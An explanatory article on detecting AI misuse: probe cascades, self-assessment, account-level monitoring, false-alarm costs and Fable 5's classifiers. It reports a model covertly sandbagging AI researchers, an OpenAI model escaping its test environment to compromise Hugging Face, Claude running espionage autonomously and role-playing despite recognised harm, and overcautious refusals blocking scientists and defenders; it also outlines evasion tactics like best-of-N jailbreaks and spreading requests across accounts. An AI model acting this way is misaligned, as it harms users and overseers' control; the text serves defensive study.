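If the exchange is harmful, the probe worked correctly, since it scored the opening as harmless and then detected the harm. Equal weights still penalise it for the opening, while softmax weights barely do. If the exchange is harmless, the last value is a false alarm, and the softmax loss is three times the equal-weight loss. This heavier penalty suits live use, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a reply.

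The probe would have a high loss on harmful exchanges if it scored everything as harmless. If a harmful exchange had the values −4, −4 and −4, the three weights would be equal and the loss would be 4.02. Training therefore teaches the probe to give a high value somewhere in each harmful exchange, but doesn't specify where.

Sharma and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. The probe read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and let through about 1.4% of attacks. That was better than the small classifier from the first stage of their cascade and nearly as good as the larger one from the second. Performance dropped when they removed either the smoothing or the softmax weights, and it was worst without both. It also dropped when the probe read fewer layers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the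 external classifiers did.

### Four systems compared

The final system uses a probe as its first stage. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two results:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Combining the probe and the classifier works because they make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers, even though all three were trained on similar data. In tests, the probe and the classifier together let through fewer attacks than either alone or two external classifiers together.

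From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which recorded verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused in a live deployment.

Since the probe uses almost no compute, the system uses on average about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The earlier cascade used 43%, about eight times as much, which matches the reduction that Sharma and colleagues report. They also report a hundredfold reduction in a laboratory test, but that would require escalating only about 1% of traffic.

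| System | Model guarded | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
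| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system requires about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The evidence for better security is weaker because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If they find vulnerabilities at random and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for that rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts for the final system and 0.010 to 0.032 for the oldest design, so the two overlap. If both systems were equally secure, the final one would do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time.

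The systems tested also guarded different models, although Sharma and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model they guard. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants practice questions. These changes were meant to make the red-teaming more effective, so they may have made the later tests harder to pass. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

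Sharma and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older figure comes from a different set of rules and a sample of 5,000 conversations. The final system refuses about a third less than their rebuilt version of the old design, which refused 0.073%, but more than either of the two systems in between. These figures include correct refusals, so the final system wrongly refuses at most 0.05% of traffic. Some users may be refused more often than the average. In the 2025 system, the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

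### Why long prompts defeat simple probes

Google DeepMind faced a different problem when it developed probes for Gemini: some inputs were very long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes judge only the input, but people sometimes paste in whole codebases, and the long prompts in the tests had up to a million tokens.

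A simple linear probe averages its values over the whole prompt. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request has a value of 10, and every other token has a value of −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.2, which leans towards "harmful". In a prompt of a million tokens, the average is −0.9998, almost the same as it would be without the request.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. If each harmful token in the example has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the weighted average for a 10,000-token prompt is 6.3, which is clearly harmful. For a million-token prompt, it falls to −0.8 because the small weights of the ordinary tokens add up.

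Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe uses the highest token value in the prompt instead of an average. It finds this maximum for each of several sets of learned weights and adds the results. Ordinary text can no longer dilute a harmful request, but a single ordinary token with a misleadingly high value can cause a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million has such a value, about 1% of 10,000-token prompts will contain one, compared with 63% of million-token prompts.

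Their rolling attention probe is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average within each stretch of 10 tokens and takes the highest. A stray token has less influence than in MultiMax, and text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the result. Anthropic's smoothing follows much the same logic.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged | Overall error |
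|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 11.4% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 10.1% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 6.7% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 7.0% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 14.1% | 2.04% |

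The overall error also covers other tests, and it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A developer with different priorities might rank the detectors differently.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but was 22 times as expensive because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The rolling attention probe had nearly the same overall error after training only on shorter prompts. Full LLMs can also fail on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is cheaper than Flash, missed 55% of the long attacks.

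Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better probes. After trying about 2,500 designs, it had closed roughly half the gap between the attention probe and the best performance they thought possible. Its best designs took the highest value over the prompt, much as MultiMax does. One had an overall error of 2.53%, which was not statistically significantly different from the rolling attention probe's.

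None of the detectors handled disguised requests well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the rolling attention probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. Cybersecurity is especially hard for detectors because attackers and defenders ask such similar questions, so these error rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which concern weapons and come from different tests.

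### Asking an LLM only when the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues pair the probe with an LLM instructed to detect attacks. The probe alone passes prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, so the LLM decides only the cases in between. In Anthropic's final system, by contrast, the probe can't cause a refusal without the second stage.

The two-threshold design saves compute by skipping the further check on obvious attacks, but if the probe confidently flags a harmless exchange, it now raises a false alarm directly. The thresholds are chosen on separate validation data to minimize error at each level of compute.

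The probe alone cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as the LLMs. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than the best share to the LLM raised the error, so the probe was evidently classifying some prompts correctly that the LLM got wrong. But the margins of error were too wide to rank most of the tested combinations reliably.

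The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But for the cascade that sends 8% of prompts to Flash, the cost formula gives at least 8% of Flash's cost, or about a twelfth. Either the two figures come from different settings, or the escalated prompts were much shorter than average. The second explanation is plausible because running an LLM on a million tokens costs far more than running it on a few hundred. In a product whose prompts vary this much in length, q should be the escalated share of the computing work, not the share of prompts. If the longest prompts were the most likely to look suspicious, using the share of prompts would underestimate the cost.

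### Use in live products

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now used in public versions of Gemini. They don't report how often those probes flag real traffic, so the only accuracy figures come from the test sets.

OpenAI introduced similar checks in 2026 with two of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that focus on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check determines whether to block the reply or let it continue. Only users whose exchanges look suspicious would notice the delay.

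NeuralTrust also describes a cascade that works on text. A fast classifier identifies conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policy. This first stage detects topics, while Anthropic's detects signs of misuse. A topic is easier to recognise and may be harder to disguise, but the classifier will also escalate honest questions from biology students.

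OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models. That figure covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't measure what the activation classifiers contribute. It also doesn't measure how much of the blocked activity was actually harmful, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder honest users.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had added the activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse and said that the safeguards for its next model, Astra, build on them. It warned that the extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't seem related to cybersecurity.

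Only a company that runs the model can use a probe. A music application that sends its requests to another firm's LLM normally receives text, not activations. Its developers could still build a cascade from external detectors, for example by having a small retrieval-based classifier pass the searches it is uncertain about to an LLM judge. This would help with a search like "I Deserve to Bleed" only if the classifier gave it an uncertain score and the judge recognised the song.

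## What can be detected only after the reply, or across many requests?

After the reply is sent, an operator has no time limit and can have the strongest model available review the conversation and compare it with other traffic. But the user already has the reply, so the review can only limit what happens next.

How much later detection helps depends on how long the misuse lasts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an intruder went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours, so detection the next day would have been too late for that victim. In another, a criminal used the same method to attack about 30 AI companies over four days, and most of them might still have been protected if the misuse had been detected a day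 after it began.

Some misuse is clear from a single conversation, but some is visible only in an account's full history or in the combined traffic of many accounts that one group controls. Analyzing more traffic gives a detector more evidence, but the operator has to store more data and work out which traffic belongs together.

### A model that reviews its own conversations

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has Claude review each conversation it takes part in:

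1. Claude replies to the user as usual.
2. The system adds a short instruction to the end of the conversation, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation".
3. Claude writes a compact assessment. It states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. One sentence gives the reason.

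The system repeats this after every reply. Recording refusals separately lets reviewers distinguish a failed attempt from one that produced harmful content.

A commenter on the BELLS team's post estimated that using a model to monitor itself would roughly double the computation. Self-assessment avoids most of this increase by reusing the KV cache, which stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, that the LLM's layers compute for each token. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to take information from them. With both stored, it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

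If a conversation has 10,000 tokens and the instruction and assessment add 100, a separate judge has to process all 10,100, while Claude processes only the last 100. The saving is less than a hundredfold because each new token still attends to the stored keys and values of the earlier ones. Those keys and values depend on a model's weights and a different model can't use them, so the saving is available only if the model that had the conversation also reviews it.

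Self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is another LLM with instructions, so these percentages measure agreement between two automated judges rather than recall.

Recall measured against a stronger classifier can differ a lot from true recall. Suppose 1,250 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 1,000 of them and nothing else. If self-assessment flags 780 of those 1,000, its measured recall is 78%. Its true recall is 62% if it misses the other 250 harmful conversations, and 82% if it flags them all. In the second case, the comparison would count those 250 correct flags as false alarms.

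Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic hadn't found in other ways, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. This is good evidence that the extra check is worth having, though it doesn't show how much misuse remains undetected. Zhang and colleagues also expect the assessments to improve with each new model, since the reviewer is always as capable as the model it reviews.

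### Can a model judge what it has just done?

In self-assessment, the same model that replied judges the conversation, with the same persuasive text in its context. If a role-play convinced Claude that a request was acceptable, Claude might describe the whole conversation as acceptable too. O’Shei (2026) points out in a blog post, *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, that a small external classifier may understand less but is at least isolated from whatever persuaded the main model.

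This may not always happen, because in earlier tests models' verdicts often didn't match their behaviour. Mariaccia and colleagues had early-2025 models respond to prompts and also asked them whether the same prompts were harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of the prompts, and Mistral Large and Grok-2 on more than half. The researchers describe these as cases where a model answered a question it had correctly classed as harmful. But according to their chart's caption, the figures also include prompts that a model classed as harmless but refused, so the share of harmful questions answered may be lower.

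If a model answers a question it would classify as harmful, asking it for that classification could catch requests it failed to refuse. O'Shei's objection remains open, though, because the BELLS models classified each prompt in response to a fresh question, whereas self-assessment comes at the end of a conversation in which the model may already have complied.

The 78% and 94% figures don't settle it either, because they presumably include many conversations in which Claude refused and had nothing to excuse. Agreement could be lower where it complied. A more direct test would be to give a fresh copy of Claude the same transcripts as documents to judge, and compare its verdicts with the self-assessments. O'Shei expects businesses to use self-assessment alongside fixed controls that the model can't override, which seems sensible whatever the test showed.

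### Patterns in an account's history

Reviewing an account's history can reveal more than reviewing its conversations one at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone resubmits the same prompt hundreds of times with small changes until a version gets past the safeguards. The successful attempt may look like a single odd message, but the account's history contains hundreds of near copies.

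Even a weak detector can identify a malicious account if it has enough requests. Suppose a detector flags 10% of a malicious user's requests and 1% of an honest user's. It would be nearly useless for blocking, since it misses nine harmful requests in ten. After 200 requests each, the malicious user has 20 flags on average and the honest user has two. If the operator reviews every account with at least eight flags, it will catch more than 99.9% of these malicious users and wrongly review about 0.1% of the honest ones.

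This calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent. A virologist whose daily work resembles misuse will trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, so a longer history makes the account look worse. The method also fails if the malicious user spreads the 200 requests evenly over 20 accounts, because each account then has one flag on average and almost none reaches eight.

Counting flags also doesn't show how requests fit together, which was the distinctive feature of the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and Claude carried out most of the operation on its own.

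Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared this campaign with other cyber misuse. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage.

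The espionage group had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many, and several low-risk attackers used more. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with the risk score (r = 0.27). The campaign stood out because its operators had connected Claude to open-source security testing tools and let it chain the stages of an attack, from finding targets to taking data, deciding what to do next as it went.

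In the study, the steps alone didn't distinguish the most dangerous group from lesser attackers, so a judge that rated each step separately would have underestimated this campaign. The study doesn't show that the steps looked innocent, because Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts for malicious activity.

Reviewing one session at a time can also miss connections between sessions. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations. A lead AI agent divided the work among many others running in parallel, and the group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions. Anyone reviewing a single agent's session would have seen only part of the plan.

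### Evidence from outside the conversation

Even an account's full history sometimes leaves out the most important evidence. One account in Anthropic's threat report belonged to an operation that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The operation used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Adapting an article for another audience is ordinary editorial work, but the account's history did contain a clue, because the operation had Claude rewrite the same stories with opposite political slants.

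Stronger evidence appeared publicly on 11 September 2025, when the supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found the account while investigating influence operations in the region. The operation had probably been running for several months by the time Anthropic disrupted it, since it registered its sites in mid-2025 and the report covers disruptions from December onwards. In another case, Anthropic discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators.

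A network of more than 20 dating apps shows how little a single conversation may reveal. A Chinese app studio advertised its service as fully human but used Claude to play most of the people its customers met. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Customers had to pay for more messages once they used up their allowance.

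The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app. They included a rule that the personas never disclose that they were automated, but the developer of an app whose users know they are talking to an AI might include the same rule to keep the character consistent. The fraud depended on what the studio told its customers, which Claude had no access to.

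In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a customer disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character. Mariaccia and colleagues measured the same mismatch between a model's judgement and its behaviour. A self-assessment might have flagged these exchanges, but Claude recognised the harm so rarely that most conversations would probably have gone unflagged.

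Anthropic doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the dating apps or how long they had been running before April. It says most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude, and that its checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. The personas sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, so each extra day before detection meant roughly 170,000 more.

### Linking thousands of accounts

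The largest case in the report concerns distillation, here training a rival model on Claude's replies without permission. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of at most about 860 per account. That is heavy use, but a busy coding agent might send as many.

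The requests mostly concerned software and other technical tasks, with a fixed instruction for Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. A single developer could have good reasons to include that instruction, but it is much harder to explain innocently when it comes from thousands of accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

Anthropic generally finds these networks through metadata, meaning information about the traffic rather than its content, and through irregular activity. It then tries to attribute the accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them together. Banning them individually achieves less. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. (Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and the judgement that this counts as misuse is its own.)

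A real-time check can also prompt a later investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. The classifier blocked all the related exchanges, but investigators looked further, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

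They found that such requests normally came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. It routed traffic through the United States to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and used a service that kept no record of the conversations. Its developers had also built a way to redirect requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. A classifier judging one request could not have detected any of this. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

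Linking traffic to the right person is difficult because an account may have more than one user. One activist hacker worked for a month with stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's account. The hacker's software spread requests over several keys to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. Banning those accounts would have cut off the victims as well as the attacker. In another case, a reseller used one account to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Treating those messages as one person's history could make honest customers look like accomplices.

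### Monitoring without keeping customers' data

A provider can't compare requests that it has deleted. Some businesses have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider deletes their prompts and replies after processing them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required even these customers to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models. By default, its staff could not read the stored conversations, but approved reviewers could read those that automated systems had flagged.

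Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) therefore announced a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls. The system entered public beta in November 2026, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

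The customer's own cloud account stores the prompts and replies, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattack capabilities or activity that suggests a stolen login. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security staff retrieve the case and investigate it using their own records. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

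This arrangement works best when the customer wants to find the problem. A bank would want to know that someone had stolen its API key, or that one of its AI agents had broken into a database without being asked. It works less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse. A warning to the biology platform's operators would mainly have told them that the system had noticed them. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, which should exclude some such customers. The system may also miss attacks spread across customers. If it analyses each company's data separately, an attacker who switches between several companies' stolen keys leaves only part of the pattern with each.

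OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which was then in testing with early customers. It also looks for patterns across related interactions without letting the company's staff read them. Customers can keep the content on their own infrastructure, and OpenAI was developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

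When the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to take action, which lets it stop a malicious customer. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can share the relevant conversations in an appeal.

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. False alarms are a particular concern with this design because the provider's staff can't read a flagged conversation to check whether the system was right.

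## What do false alarms cost, and what can a product do besides block?

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose a product receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious, and its detector has a recall of 90%, so it catches 90. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests:

precision = 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

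A false-positive rate of 0.05%, about the share of real traffic that Anthropic's cascade with a probe flagged, leaves 500 false alarms and a precision of 15%. Better recall helps much less, since the first detector's precision would still be only 1% if it caught every malicious request. For half its flags to be correct at 90% recall, a detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 11,000.

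Even at a precision of 0.9%, a flagged request is about 90 times as likely to be malicious as a random one, which is a good reason to look more closely but a poor reason to refuse it. But if a person spent two minutes on each flag, the first detector would create 336 hours of work per million requests and the second about 20.

False alarms also affect some users much more than others. Suppose security researchers and biologists send 1% of the requests but get 400 of the 500 false alarms. Their false-positive rate is then 4%, compared with 0.01% for everyone else. An operator who watches only the 0.05% average could believe the detector bothers almost nobody, even though a virologist runs into false alarms every day.

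### Why the threshold depends on the harm

Suppose a lower threshold would raise recall from 90% to 97% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1%. In a million requests, it would catch seven more malicious ones and wrongly flag about 9,500 more harmless ones. The change is worthwhile only if missing a malicious request is at least 1,360 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. Few people would think missing a request for an offensive song is that bad, but the ratio could be far higher for detailed help with a biological weapon.

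The same reasoning gives a rule for a single request, where p is the probability that it is malicious:

flag if p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If a miss is 1,360 times as bad as a false alarm, the product should flag any request with a p above 0.07%.

However, a detector's score usually differs from p, because developers often train on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A score of 0.9 then means the odds that a request is harmful are 9 to 1 in that mixture. If only one request in 10,000 is malicious in live traffic, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, or a p of 0.09%. With a threshold of 0.9, more than 99.9% of the users flagged at that score would be honest.

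The rule also leaves out who is harmed. False alarms harm honest users, and misses harm the victims of misuse. The operator chooses the threshold but is affected by either kind of error mainly through lost customers, bad publicity and pressure from governments.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose a low threshold for flagging requests to Claude Fable 5. On 9 June 2026, it released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the product was supposed to tell the user.

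According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with a share of requests, because if each session contained 50 requests, flagging one request in 1,000 at random would affect 4.9% of sessions. The figure is also an average, and in biology and chemistry Fable 5 handed over most requests by design. Anthropic reasoned that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons might no longer be enough for such a capable model.

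Scientists noticed the false alarms at once. Silicon Canals reported that the classifiers flagged questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and basic cancer mechanisms. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, found that the switch to Opus 4.8 happened on the first message of nearly every session, including one containing only the word "hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The greeting could hardly have triggered the switch, so the classifier may have reacted to something else attached to the session, or malfunctioned. Famulare also described the switch as silent.

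Outside testers triggered the same filters. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, most of them science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

Under one safeguard, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer to users who asked for help developing advanced language models, without telling them. Willison (2026), quoting Anthropic's system card, pointed out that the methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's activations. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

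*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes researchers' angry reaction to the limits, including from some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. An honest user who sees a false alarm can at least rephrase the request or go elsewhere, but a hidden one could lead a researcher to conclude that an idea doesn't work when the poor result came from the limits on the model.

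Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make this safeguard visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8, as with the other safeguards. It also warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers. According to a statement that Willison reproduced, it was originally hidden because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Users who can see when a classifier fires can reword a request until it doesn't, so the developer has to cover similar wordings too, including some that honest people use.

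On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Anthropic maintains that the researchers' method gave access only to routine defensive work, which less capable models could also do.

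Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* that dozens of security experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Defenders stood to lose work such as Mozilla's use of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed. This is a stronger argument for restoring Mythos 5 than for restoring Fable 5, whose classifiers were already blocking much of that kind of work.

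The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

In the same announcement, Anthropic says it sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. It is meant to reduce the number of harmful requests missed and to contain jailbreaks, because a method that gets only slightly past the classifier reaches material in the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Many of Fable 5's false alarms were therefore intended, and retraining the classifier to match its policy more accurately would not have removed them.

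Anthropic later narrowed the policy by rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retraining it on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a weaker model in the company's tests. Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms and schoolbook biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish how many harmful requests each version missed, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from accepting more risk.

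The next version brought a similar change for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the result both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because some interventions are correct. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them.

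### Refusals during a live attack

A false alarm does the most harm when the user can't wait. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues that security teams now face this problem regularly. Its main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test.

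Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the logs with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company's complaint that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs away from outside companies.

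Bianco points out that few organisations could make that switch during an emergency. The rest would have to do the analysis by hand while the attack continued. Attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, so Bianco thinks the safeguards mainly slow down defenders. The post advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to keep another model ready.

One incident doesn't show how common the problem is, but there is other evidence of it. Chat models refused about a third of the malware-analysis requests in the student defence competition. A practitioner quoted by SC Media still uses Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models block more legitimate analysis.

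Anthropic's main reply, in its August post on biology, is that Fable 5, one of its strongest models, could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. It adds that such users know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Legitimate research can also look dangerous. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A text-based filter needs a low threshold to stop most malicious users when neither topic nor wording distinguishes them from legitimate researchers.

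Anthropic also argues that a broad filter allowed it to release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier. A biologist whose questions go to Opus 4.8 is no worse off than if Fable 5 had not been released, since Opus 4.8 was already available, but is much worse off than with an unfiltered Fable 5. Both comparisons are fair, but the comparison with no release gets weaker the longer the broad filter stays in place.

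The disagreement depends largely on how far the guarded model is ahead of the unguarded ones. If it is far ahead, a refusal denies an attacker something valuable, but if a free model is nearly as good, the refusal barely hinders the attacker and still delays the defender. Bianco believes downloadable models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The lead can also differ by subject, so a company might reasonably keep a strict filter for virology and relax the one for log analysis.

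### Handing the request to a weaker model

Each alternative to blocking makes a false alarm less harmful, so a lower threshold is easier to justify. If a weaker model's answer is a tenth as bad for an honest user as a refusal, the break-even ratio in the earlier example falls from 1,360 to 136. This assumes that the weaker model gives a malicious user nothing useful.

That assumption is reasonable when the harm requires rare ability. Opus 4.8 can explain a good deal of biology, but Anthropic considers it much less capable of helping someone carry out dangerous research. The assumption is a poor one for a music application, because almost any language model can write a racist song. Using a weaker model would make the lyrics worse without reducing the harm.

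When a product sends flagged requests to a weaker model, honest users whose requests are flagged get less capable answers, and a long task may suffer if the model changes halfway through. The operator has to keep a second model running. A malicious user still gets some help and, if the product announces the switch, learns which wordings to avoid. The developer must also keep checking what the weaker model can do. Anthropic moved Fable 5's flagged biology requests from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5 because it judged that Opus 5 was also less dangerous than Fable 5 in biology. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own filter, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the requests it flags go to Opus 4.8.

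### Asking the user a question

A product can also ask what the user wants. When somebody types "I Deserve to Bleed", a music application could ask whether they want to hear similar songs or write new lyrics. The answer provides the information the detector lacked. A user gains little by lying, because falsely choosing "similar songs" only produces a list of songs.

Asking users about their task is safer than asking about their identity or motive, which they can easily lie about. This depends on the product then doing only what the answer describes.

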